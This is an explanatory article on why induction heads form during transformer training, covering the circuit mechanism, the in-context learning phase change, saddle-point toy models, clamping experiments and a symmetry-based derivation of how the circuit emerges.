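# Why induction heads form during training: the roles of data, optimiser and architecture

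## What an induction head is and what is seen when one forms

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network used in most current language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word in the text and raises the probability of the word that followed it. For example, once a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely each time "Mrs" appears again. The same head will continue a repeated string of random symbols, because it uses the text in front of the model and needs no stored knowledge of which words go together.

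*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), from the AI company Anthropic, first described induction heads in an analysis of transformers with one and two layers. Less than three months later, an overlapping group at Anthropic published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). It reported that induction heads appear abruptly early in training, and that the model's ability to use its context jumps in the same short period. Most research on how these heads form builds on this observation. The heads form in networks of very different sizes, although nobody programs them in.

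### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands of entries. At each position, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats, and lowering it by 0.4 nats multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 1.5.

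Training lowers the average of this loss. The model starts with random weights, which are the numbers in its matrices. At each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and an optimiser nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the loss on that batch. This is called gradient descent, and the gradient is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each weight. Researchers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints or snapshots, and can later test what the model could do at each one.

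Each position in the network has its own vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector starts as the embedding of the token at that position, and each layer uses it and adds something to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them removes it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into logits.

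Attention heads are the parts that carry information from one position to another. A head multiplies the residual vector $x_i$ at position $i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at position $i$ and all earlier positions $j$, and turns the results into weights that sum to one:

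$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Queries and keys determine where the head reads from, while values and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what it passes on. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable, which makes induction heads easy to describe. A standard layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position's vector independently. The induction circuit does not need an MLP, and the cleanest evidence comes from "attention-only" models without MLPs.

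### What one layer can do

A model without attention can only predict the next token from the current one. It can learn, for example, that "Obama" often follows "Barack". With one attention layer, it can also learn what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which are rules that make token C more likely to come next when the current token is B and token A occurred somewhere earlier. In the one-layer model they examined, 10 of the 12 heads were mostly copying, which means they attended to an earlier token that could plausibly come next and made it more likely.

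That is already a crude use of context, but the weights fix in advance which continuations are plausible. It also causes errors, because a single head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

To continue a pattern, a head must attend to a token because of what came before it. A first-layer head cannot do this because the key at each position is computed only from the token there and, depending on the design, its place in the sequence. An earlier head must first add information about what came before to the token's vector.

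### The circuit on four tokens

Given the sequence A B C A, the model should predict B next. The circuit that does this needs two attention heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one just before it and writes information about that token into the residual stream.

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head writes there | Match with the query "A" at position 4 |
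|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful, since no token precedes it | no |
| 2 | B | "the token before this was A" | yes |
| 3 | C | "the token before this was B" | no |
| 4 | A | "the token before this was C" | no |

In the later layer, the induction head forms its query at position 4 from the current token, A, and its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. Only the key at position 2 matches the query, so nearly all the attention goes there. The value at position 2 carries the token there, B, and the head's output raises the logit of B.

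A head that compared tokens directly with tokens would land on position 1, the earlier A itself, and learn nothing about what came after. The shift of the keys by one place is the whole trick. In symbols, if $e(t)$ is the embedding of token $t$, the induction head's attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is approximately

$$e(t_i)^{\top} M\, e(t_{j-1}), \qquad M = W_Q^{\top} W_K\, W_O' W_V'$$

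where the primed matrices belong to the previous-token head and the others to the induction head. The match works when $M$ gives high values for the same token on both sides. Four matrices from two layers therefore have to fit together before the head attends to the right place, and the induction head's own value and output matrices must then pass on the token found there. The identity of that token plays no part in the match and is all that matters for the copy.

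If the current token has not occurred before, the heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to the special start marker at the beginning of the text and add almost nothing.

Tests on small models support much of this account. Elhage and colleagues ran their two-layer model on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are no help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. In every induction head, the matrix that does the matching and the one that does the copying also had mostly positive eigenvalues, which roughly indicates that a matrix maps things onto themselves. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a more quantitative test in a comment published alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues. His team replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions and measured how much of each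 head's benefit remained. For the previous-token head, attending exactly to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and otherwise to the first token recovered about 65%, and allowing matches on two preceding tokens raised this to about 75%. The account of the previous-token head is thus nearly complete for these small models, but about a quarter of the induction head's benefit is still unexplained.

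Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different construction in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. In this construction, the earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and fetches their position, and the induction head moves that position forward by one. The behaviour is the same, which is one reason to define induction heads by what they do.

### Measuring induction

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Using random tokens excludes heads that merely copy words that would be plausible anyway.

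The usual measure of the first property is the prefix-matching score. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, take a random sequence of $n$ tokens, normally 50, show it to the model twice in a row, and average over the second copy:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha^{h}_{\,i,\; i-n+1}$$

The token at position $i$ first occurred at $i-n$, so the token after that occurrence is at $i-n+1$. With $n = 50$, the head should attend from position 51 to position 2, and from position 52 to position 3. A perfect head scores 1, and a head that spread its attention evenly over all positions so far would score about 0.014. Olsson and colleagues used 25 random tokens repeated four times, so their scores are only loosely comparable with later ones.

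A high prefix-matching score shows that a head attends to the right place. Researchers measure copying separately, by passing the head's output straight to the logits and checking how much it raises the attended token relative to others. In a 40-layer model, for example, Olsson and colleagues found a head that helps with translation and scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, on a scale from −1 to 1. They suspect that later layers process its output further, which this direct measure cannot detect. In their models with more than 16 layers, they also found a few heads that match prefixes well but lower the matched token's logit, so these heads do not meet the definition of an induction head.

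The third measure, recall accuracy, is how often the whole model's top prediction in the second copy is correct. Aoyama and colleagues tracked all three kinds of measure in a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model and saw them change abruptly at about the same time, with recall accuracy slightly behind. Accuracy lags because it counts only the top prediction, so it stays at zero even as the right token moves from rank 50,257 to rank 2. An all-or-nothing measure like this can make a capability that improves smoothly seem to emerge suddenly, but prefix matching and the loss are continuous, and they also change abruptly.

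### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, each from a single training run. Twelve were small models of one to six layers, half of them attention-only. Each of these trained for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens, and 200 snapshots of each were saved. Six were full-scale models with between 13 million and 13 billion parameters, with 14 or 15 snapshots each. The rest were either small models trained only on internet books or variants and controls for an architecture experiment.

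To track the use of context without relying on a particular task, they defined an in-context learning score as the loss at the 500th token of a passage minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many passages. The score is negative when a model benefits from the extra 450 tokens, because its loss is lower at the later position, so its absolute value is normally quoted. This value was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats within a narrow window, and stayed there for the rest of training.

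Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window, as did a bump in the training loss. A loss curve normally flattens as training goes on, but here it briefly steepened, the only time it did so during training. The loss averages over all kinds of text, so most new skills have no visible effect on it, and a change that produces a visible bump must have affected a great many tokens. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" calls the episode a phase change, by analogy with melting ice.

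They also looked at single tokens, using the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*. Across the phase change, predictions mostly changed where text repeats. The model became much better at finishing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. This error is fairly good evidence of induction, since general improvement in language modelling would not produce it. The example is only one paragraph, though, which they say they chose for illustration.

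One-layer models formed no induction heads, their loss curves had no bump, and their in-context learning scores never rose much. The loss of the deeper small models first diverged from the one-layer model's loss at the phase change.

The final score was about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the part of the text that the score covers. The score is therefore a poor measure of a model's overall capability.

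### When it happens

Later papers disagree about when the phase change happens because the original paper gives two ranges. In their main text, Olsson and colleagues put it at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which for the large models is perhaps 1–2% of training. In the technical details, they give about 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models. Aoyama and colleagues quote the lower range and cite another study that found formation anywhere from 64 million to 2 billion tokens. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the higher range in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey of the field. Neither range is universal, because the timing depends on the training set-up.

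The discrepancy bears on Olsson and colleagues' argument that no scheduled change in the training settings coincides with the phase change. The learning rate, which sets the size of each step, was still ramping up over the first 1.5 billion tokens, inside the lower window. They also reduced weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, at about 5 billion tokens, the edge of the higher window. But the one-layer models in the same series of training runs show no phase change, so the schedule alone cannot be the cause.

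### Which of this is correlation

The observation that induction heads and in-context learning arrive together concerns only their timing, which was measured coarsely in the full-scale models. Snapshots of these models were taken at doubling intervals, for most of them at about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens around the period in question. Two changes that occur between one snapshot and the next may be far apart. All models trained on the same dataset also saw the same text in the same order.

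Olsson and colleagues themselves raise the most troublesome alternative, which is that the phase change may be the point at which a model first learns to make its layers work together. Induction heads would then be one of several mechanisms that result, and the others could account for much of the gain in in-context learning. Larger models have more heads, so they have more room for these other mechanisms.

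*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* gives causal evidence for small models, from tests that removed heads one at a time, during and after training, while holding all attention patterns fixed. In attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads. In models with MLPs, the paper treats the same test as only suggestive that induction heads play a *primary* role, because heads and MLPs interact. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score, probably because damaging a model's ordinary predictions leaves more for copying to do. The paper reports no such ablations for full-scale models, and it labels as "correlational" the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning there. Altering the architecture so that a single layer could do the matching shifted the formation of the heads and the jump in in-context learning together,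 which is evidence against coincidence, at least in small models.

Barez and colleagues point out that removing a head from a trained network shows that the behaviour depends on the head at that checkpoint, but not whether the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop. We learn even less from it about why the circuit formed. The training objective is a single number, the average next-token loss, and no term in it refers to heads, matching or copying. A model can lower that number in many ways, including by learning a simple table of which token follows which. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." We therefore still need to explain why training produces this circuit in particular.

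## Why the circuit appears suddenly after a plateau

Each part of the circuit lowers the loss only to the extent that the other parts already work. A previous-token head barely lowers the loss on its own, because the prediction stays the same until a later head uses its output. An induction head without a previous-token head has nothing to match its query against. Even a head that attends to the right position does not lower the loss if its value and output matrices garble the token it finds there.

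Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. At the start of training no part of the circuit works, so the gradient for building any one part is tiny but not quite zero, and the loss stays on a plateau. Each part improves slightly, which strengthens the gradients for the others, so improvement accelerates until the whole circuit forms in a short time. On this account, the phase change needs no sudden trigger inside the model.

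The sudden appearance of induction heads does not seem to require a special stretch of training text. Olsson and colleagues trained their models on the same text in the same order, so such a stretch could in principle have set off the change. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contributed most to induction heads in a language model, and found them spread evenly across training, although the induction scores jumped within a short window. Influential samples from well before or after that window were also effective when the researchers moved them into it, and the heads kept developing even when 95% of the window's samples were masked.

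### A circuit made of three numbers

Suppose a circuit has three parts with strengths $a$, $b$ and $c$, and works only as well as their product. If the product should be 1, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, $a$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

and the equations for $b$ and $c$ have the same form. The important factor is $bc$: the speed at which one part improves depends on how good the other two are.

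Let all three start at 0.01. Each then grows at a rate of only 0.0001. They stay equal, so one number $s$ can stand for all of them, and while $s$ is small its equation is roughly $ds/dt = s^2$. The solution is

$$s(t) = \frac{0.01}{1 - 0.01\,t}$$

which shoots up as $t$ approaches $1/0.01 = 100$. (The real $s$ levels off at 1.) At $t = 90$ the loss has gone from 0.500 to 0.499. At $t = 98$ it is still 0.40, and at $t = 100$ it is about 0.004. Someone watching only the loss would conclude that nothing happened for 90 units, yet all three parts had become ten times stronger in that time.

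If $c$ is fixed at 1, as if that part were supplied ready-made, the equation for small $s$ becomes $ds/dt = s$. Then $s$ grows exponentially and reaches about 1 after $\ln(100) \approx 4.6$ units, so there is still a short plateau. If $b$ and $c$ are both fixed at 1, the equation is $da/dt = 1 - a$, and the loss falls exponentially from the start, halving about every 0.35 units, with no plateau.

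| Parts still to learn | Growth while small | Wait from a start of 0.01 | Wait from a start of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| three | $ds/dt = s^2$ | 100 | 1,000 |
| two | $ds/dt = s$ | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| one | $da/dt = 1 - a$ | none | none |

With three parts, the length of the plateau is very sensitive to the starting strengths. In a real network, each "strength" represents a whole matrix or more, and its starting value represents how closely the random initial weights align with a useful direction. In a space of many dimensions, this alignment is usually weak.

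### Why the loss is flat there

When $a = b = c = 0$, the gradient is zero, but the loss can still fall. Raising all three numbers by a small $\varepsilon$ changes the loss from ½ to about $½ - \varepsilon^3$, while lowering one and raising the other two gives about $½ + \varepsilon^3$. Such a point is called a saddle point, and the plateau is the time that training spends near it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) proves the same for a version of the model in which $a$, $b$ and $c$ are vectors. It also shows why training escapes the saddle much more slowly with three parts than with two. With two parts, the loss falls by $\varepsilon^2$, so the surface curves downwards and growth is exponential, whereas with three the curvature at the saddle is also zero.

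Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, prove that the table's three cases also hold for ordinary layered networks with smooth activation functions. If $r$ layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$ and the rest at normal scale, the time to leave the first plateau does not grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks for $r = 1$, grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for $r = 2$, and grows like $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ for $r \ge 3$. The growth rate depends on the number of layers that start small, and the total depth changes only the constants. The theorem covers networks with a single output and no attention, so it supports the mechanism but does not apply directly to induction heads.

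The closest calculation for a transformer is in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026). Its models predict sequences of states, and each sequence has its own table of random probabilities that determines which state follows which. The paper simplifies a two-layer transformer until two numbers mainly determine how the circuit forms. $\delta$ measures how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the second layer matches on the first layer's output. In a rough calculation, the loss changes only with the product $\beta\delta$, which gives the same two-part saddle as before.

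The product is also positive when $\beta$ and $\delta$ are both negative, but negative values do not make an induction circuit. Gibson and colleagues' more careful calculation shows why training does not go that way half the time. It includes two weak extra terms that push $\beta$ and $\delta$ upwards from the beginning. The push on $\delta$, for example, arises because a sequence is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. Once both numbers are around one, the softmax in the attention formula makes the gentle slope of the loss much steeper. When Gibson and colleagues removed the correlation that pushes $\delta$ directly, $\delta$ grew with the square of time instead of in proportion to it, as expected if only $\beta$ was still driving its growth. This is good evidence that the parts reinforce each other. The extra terms also mean that their model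 starts on a very slight slope next to a saddle, so the waiting times in the table above should not apply to it exactly.

### Supplying parts of the circuit during training

Singh and colleagues, from University College London and Google DeepMind, tested whether a trained induction circuit can be separated into parts in the same way as the toy model. Their task uses Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each sequence shows two characters, each followed by a label, then repeats one of the characters, and the model has to give its label. After "A 0 B 1 A", the answer is 0. Every sequence assigns labels afresh from a set of five, so memorising which label goes with which character doesn't help. Most runs used 50 characters with one drawing of each, which makes 78,400 different training sequences.

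Singh and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only transformer, with eight heads per layer, using the Adam optimiser. Its accuracy soon reached 50% and stayed there, because it had learned to divide its probability evenly between the two labels in the sequence. This gives a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats. (Guessing among all five labels would give 20% accuracy and a loss of about 1.61 nats.) Then the loss dropped suddenly to nearly zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. The model also did well on characters and pairs of labels it had not seen in training, so it had not just memorised its sequences.

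They divided the circuit's work into five computations:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token into the current position.
3. A second-layer head reads its queries, keys and values from the right parts of the residual stream.
4. It matches the query to the right key.
5. It copies the label found there to the output.

Then they *clamped* some of these computations, fixing the relevant activations at the values of a perfect circuit from the first step of training, and let the network learn the rest. The idea comes from optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control chosen nerve cells. The plateau should remain if several of the parts left to learn depend on each other, but if only one part is left, the loss should fall exponentially from the start.

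Fixing weights would have been simpler, but it gave confusing results. A new network given the trained first layer of another network learned much faster if the two had started from the same random weights, even though first layers from different starts also worked. Networks trained from different starts evidently put the same information in different directions of the residual stream, so a second layer has to learn which directions to read.

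For these tests, Singh and colleagues kept only the strongest second-layer head, which they call Head 3. They measure durations in "iterations", which appear to be training sequences.

| What they supplied | What remained to be learned | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | the whole circuit | plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 sequences |
| previous-token attention in one head (1) | everything else | almost the same |
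| the whole previous-token step (1, 2) | matching and label copying | plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 |
| label copying (value part of 3, and 5) | the previous-token step and matching | short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
| the previous-token step and label copying | matching | close to exponential |
| the previous-token step and matching | label copying | smoothly exponential |

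They conclude from this that three subcircuits have to form together. The first attends to the previous token and copies it forward, the second matches queries to keys, and the third copies the label to the output. Researchers had long suspected that the first two depend on each other, but most had assumed that copying the label was easy. Here, supplying only the third subcircuit shortened the drop in loss to about a quarter of its original duration.

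The argument is not quite complete, because none of the clamps leaves only the previous-token step to be learned, so nobody has seen that subcircuit form smoothly in isolation. Clamping the whole previous-token step also makes the second layer's task easier, because it separates two signals that the network would normally have to disentangle.

A variation on the clamping fits the product idea particularly well. Singh and colleagues fixed how strongly one head's attention favoured the correct label, then let the network learn to copy. With perfect attention, the loss fell exponentially. The fall slowed as they weakened the attention, and the usual plateau returned when the head favoured neither label. When they fixed the head on the wrong label, the loss again fell exponentially, because the network learned to subtract the label the head attended to from the two in the sequence. The toy model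 behaves the same way: if $bc$ is fixed at −1, $a$ goes to −1 as quickly as it goes to 1 when $bc$ is fixed at 1.

Ordinary measurements on checkpoints would have missed much of this. Singh and colleagues also took checkpoints from a normal run, gave each one perfect attention and measured how well it copied. Copying seemed to appear abruptly too, because in a normal run the model can't learn to copy until it has learned matching, even though copying alone is smooth to learn. This is a serious problem for research on large models, where checkpoints are often all that is available.

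Other studies have independently arrived at three parameters. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small transformer with 19 parameters and finds that three of them make up the induction head. Training only those three produced the head in much the same way, slightly faster. Gautam Reddy had earlier reproduced an abrupt drop on a similar task with a three-parameter model.

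### What delays each part

If the three subcircuits are real, making one harder to learn should delay the whole circuit, and it should be possible to tell which one caused the delay. Singh and colleagues tested this by changing the data. The phase change came later when they increased the number of character classes, and also when they increased the number of labels. The full loss curves look similar in both cases.

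In the clamped runs, adding classes slowed the matching but left the copying as quick as before, while adding labels made the copying much slower and hardly affected the matching. This makes sense, since distinguishing more characters requires a more precise match and reproducing more labels requires a more precise copy. Clamping only the previous-token step did not separate the two effects, because both changes then delayed learning. The effect of labels was slightly irregular, though, since from some random starts the network learned as fast with 15 labels as with 10.

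### Spare heads

All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some extent, although one is enough. Removing any one of them other than Head 3 from the trained model had almost no effect. Accuracy was still about 98% without Head 3, and also with Head 3 alone. Testing the weaker heads one at a time would therefore suggest that they did nothing, even though together they could replace Head 3. The first layer was also redundant, with three previous-token heads that could each serve at least one of the strongest induction heads.

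The spare heads make learning faster. Singh and colleagues retrained the model from the same random weights with only one second-layer head at a time. Every head learned the task nearly perfectly, but later than the full model. Adding any one other head to Head 3 made learning almost as fast as in the full model.

In the toy model with three parts to learn, a circuit that starts out twice as well aligned spends half as long on the plateau. This suggests that having eight heads helps by giving the network eight chances of a good start. Head 3 learned fastest when trained alone and formed first in the full model, as it would in a simple race between heads. But the remaining heads did not form in order of their speeds when trained alone, so a simple race cannot be the full explanation. Singh and colleagues considered whether later heads form to correct the mistakes of earlier ones, and found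 mixed evidence. Two of the later heads are nearly faultless on the labels that Head 3 copies worst. But on the 1,553 training sequences that Head 3 gets wrong alone, the others tend to do worse than usual, so those sequences may simply be hard.

All these experiments use one small synthetic task, on which a standard run took seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. The main clamping results held for five random starts. But every sequence in the task requires induction, and the loss counts only the final answer. In ordinary text, a model can predict most tokens at least partly by other means. Clamping also shows only what delays learning in the clamped network. Something else might delay a model that builds induction differently, as GPT-2 seems to do in some heads.

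### Plateaus in other tasks

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied small transformers on seven algorithmic tasks. In the main task, the model reads 16 numbers and must output the first number, then the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. They used a single layer with one head and left out the softmax because other researchers had blamed it for such plateaus. The loss still plateaued, and adding softmax made the plateau longer. Every training step used new examples, so memorisation could not have caused the plateau.

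During the plateau, the model could already produce the first output, which only needs copying. For the other outputs, it mostly repeated one token, and its internal vectors at different positions became nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means identical direction). The share of attention on the right positions was already rising between steps 50 and 150 while the loss hardly moved, which is the hidden progress that the toy model predicts.

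Gopalani and Hu then rescaled the attention. Multiplying it by ten at the right positions shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. The plateau nearly disappeared when they gave the model trained attention weights from a previous run, together with the embeddings these relied on. Supplying a trained MLP, or trained embeddings alone, did not remove it. The parts of this model are clearly not interchangeable, unlike those of the toy model. One possible explanation, following Rawal and DeWeese, is that only the parts that start small matter, and that an MLP with random weights is already useful enough. Gopalani and Hu do not test this, nor do they explain why attention is learned so slowly.

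*Marginals Before Conditionals* (Sahasrabudhe, 2026) uses a task that produces a plateau more like the one Singh and colleagues found. Each short string has $K$ possible answers, and a two-character selector determines which is correct. A four-layer transformer first ignored the selector and spread its probability evenly over the answers, so its loss levelled off at $\log K$, just as the Omniglot model's did at $\log 2$. Halfway through this plateau, the model had solved none of 200 sampled strings. It later solved nearly all of them within one relatively short period, which suggests that they share a single circuit. During the plateau, Sahasrabudhe measured the curvature of the loss as about 2.8 in the steepest direction and −0.005 in the direction of escape. The negative value shows that the model was at a saddle, where the loss curved downward hundreds of times more gently than it curved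 upward in the steepest direction.

One of Sahasrabudhe's results goes against the toy model. Under gradient flow, a larger learning rate follows the same path in fewer steps, but in this task raising the rate about sevenfold made the wait 3.6 times longer. Sahasrabudhe's explanation is that larger steps are noisier and keep knocking the weights off the shallow downhill path. Most of these runs used a single random seed, and waiting times varied a great deal where there were several, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The toy model does leave out noise, as well as optimisers that rescale their steps.

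The best evidence from actual language models comes from *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They tested whether models could continue a repeated string of numbers. The models came from Pythia, an open family with saved checkpoints, and ranged from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts per size. The ability appeared abruptly, but at different times for different starts. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and every model in the two largest sizes learned it, while some of the small models never did. One would expect the random start to matter this much near a saddle.

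Baherwani and colleagues then took the last checkpoint before the ability appeared and replaced its attention patterns with those of the next checkpoint in the 16 heads where this helped most. This recovered most of the missing performance. Both a previous-token head and a head that attends to the token to be copied were necessary. The earlier checkpoint must therefore have already been able to copy, and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. In the Omniglot task, by contrast, copying was one of the things that delayed the circuit. The difference may be that copying is useful on its own in natural text. Most of the heads in Elhage and colleagues' one-layer model were copying heads, even though that model had no induction circuit.

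*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* offers a more general theory, which covers some attention-based networks. It describes training as moving from one saddle to another, with each move leading to a solution that needs more units, such as attention heads. Barez and colleagues warn that nobody has fully established how such dynamics relate to the specialisation of heads in realistic transformers. They add that a sharp change in the loss does not imply a sharp change in any single component, so a study that finds only gradual change in individual heads may be correct.

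## How gradient descent builds the circuit step by step

The toy loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$ treats the circuit as three strengths from the start. A transformer, however, starts with thousands of separate weights, none of them marked as part of a circuit. A fuller explanation has to show how gradient descent finds the parts and in what order. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, from ETH Zürich, derives much of this for a small transformer whose parts are all trained together. Earlier proofs mostly covered training one part at a time, in an order chosen by the researchers.

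### The task and the model

Each sequence has $N$ pairs of an item followed by its label, then repeats one of the items as a query. The model has to output that item's label. For example, after $a_1 b_1 a_2 b_2 a_3 b_3 a_2$, the answer is $b_2$. Items and labels are random vectors of length $D$, new in every sequence, so the model can't solve the task by memorising pairs.

Each item also carries a random position vector $p_i$, and its label carries $Mp_i$, where $M$ swaps the two halves of the vector. A head that learns to undo the swap can find the item that belongs to a label. The position vectors give no other information, so the model cannot learn to attend to a fixed position, such as the fourth token.

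The transformer has two attention layers with one head each, and no MLPs. Each layer appends its output to the vector instead of adding it to the residual stream, so every piece of information keeps its own slot. Each head has a single matrix in place of separate query and key matrices, and no value matrix, so it passes on exactly what it attends to. If the rows of $X$ are the input vectors, the model computes

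$$H_1 = [\,X \mid \mathrm{softmax}(XW_1X^{\top})X\,], \qquad H_2 = [\,H_1 \mid \mathrm{softmax}(H_1W_2H_1^{\top})H_1\,], \qquad \hat{Y} = H_2W_3$$

The loss is the squared distance between the prediction at the query and the correct label. The vectors grow from length $2D$ to $4D$ and then $8D$, so the three matrices have $4D^2 + 16D^2 + 8D^2 = 28D^2$ weights in total. Some of the experiments use $D = 16$, which gives 7,168 weights.

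The derivation assumes that all weights start at exactly zero and that each step follows the gradient averaged over every possible sequence, rather than over a batch. It also assumes that the data have no preferred direction, meaning that rotating all items and labels together does not change the probability of any sequence, and neither does rotating the position vectors. Vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution satisfy this condition.

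### From 28D² weights to 19 numbers

The symmetry of the data severely limits what gradient descent can do. Let $G$ be the average gradient of the $D \times D$ block of $W_3$ that reads the token fetched by the second layer. Rotating the items and labels by a matrix $E$ turns $G$ into $E^{\top} G E$. But the rotated data have the same distribution, so the average gradient must stay the same, and $E^{\top} G E = G$ for every such $E$.

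Only multiples of the identity matrix have this property. Reflections count as rotations here, so $E$ may flip the sign of any one coordinate. That reverses the sign of every off-diagonal entry in the coordinate's row and column, so those entries must be zero. $E$ may also swap any two coordinates, which exchanges their diagonal entries, so these must be equal. A single number therefore determines how all $D^2$ weights in the block change.

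Blocks that would link content to position stay at zero, because flipping the sign of all the content vectors while keeping the position vectors fixed leaves the problem unchanged. Each block that compares positions with positions keeps two numbers, one for the identity and one for the swap $M$. The first layer has 3 numbers in total, the second has 12 and the output has 4. The all-zero starting point fits this pattern and every gradient preserves it, so the weights stay in a 19-dimensional subspace during training, however large $D$ and $N$ are.

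Each of the 19 numbers has a plain meaning. One of them controls how strongly tokens attend to tokens with similar content, for example, and another how much of the query itself reaches the output. In the experiments, three became much larger than the rest:

- $\alpha$ is how strongly each label attends to its own item in the first layer.
- $\beta$ is how strongly the query matches the items that the first layer has copied to the labels.
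- $\gamma$ is how strongly the output passes on what the second layer attends to.

Together they make an induction circuit, with $\alpha$ in the role of the previous-token head. The symmetry argument does not single out these three. That step of the proof relies on an experiment, the ablation in which training only these three gave nearly the same result.

### Why each part takes as long as it does

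A second theorem gives the timing when only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ can change. It further assumes that training follows gradient flow, all the input vectors are exactly perpendicular and of length 1 (which requires $D \ge 2N$), no token attends to itself, and the query always repeats the last item. The model cannot exploit this last condition because the random position vectors carry no information about which pair is last. The condition simplifies the algebra because only one label comes after the queried item, so only that label can have copied it.

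In the theorem, a part has emerged when its number reaches ½. Under this definition, $\gamma$ provably always emerges first, in a time of order $N$, followed by $\beta$ and then $\alpha$, both in a time of order $N^2$.

All three strengths start at zero. The toy model would stay there forever, since each of its gradients is a product of the other two strengths. The transformer does learn, because a head with zero weights still attends equally to every token. It passes on the average of the preceding tokens, which contains a little information about the correct next token.

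Copying to the output is the first part to benefit. The query's second-layer head averages over $2N$ tokens, one of which is the correct label, and passing on this average is slightly better than predicting zero. While attention stays nearly uniform, the equation is approximately

$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} \approx \frac{1-\gamma}{N}$$

so $\gamma$ reaches ½ after about $0.7N$ and settles near 1. The loss hardly notices, falling only from 1 to $1 - 1/(2N)$. Symmetry helps a lot here, because one number covers the copying of every possible label. In the clamping experiments on Omniglot, where a network had to learn to reproduce particular labels, copying accounted for much of the delay.

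Once $\gamma$ is in place, it pays for the query to attend more to the correct label. The query can recognise that label only by the item that the first layer has copied there, and an untrained first layer has copied an average of $2N-1$ tokens, in which the item is only one. The correct label also receives only $1/(2N)$ of the query's attention, so a small increase in its score has a correspondingly small effect on the output. Multiplying the two dilutions gives

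$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{\gamma}{2N^2}$$

The first layer has to wait for $\beta$, because attending more to the right item strengthens the match only if the second layer uses it. The exact relation is

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} = \beta \cdot \frac{2N-2}{2N-2+e^{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{d\beta}{dt}$$

As long as $\beta$ is below 1, $\alpha$ therefore grows more slowly than $\beta$, and this fixes their order. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* describes the first layer's gradient at this stage as very strong, but by this equation it is still only of order $1/N^2$. (The short proof in the main text makes it even smaller than that. This must be a slip, since the full proof shows that it is at least about $1/(8N^2)$.)

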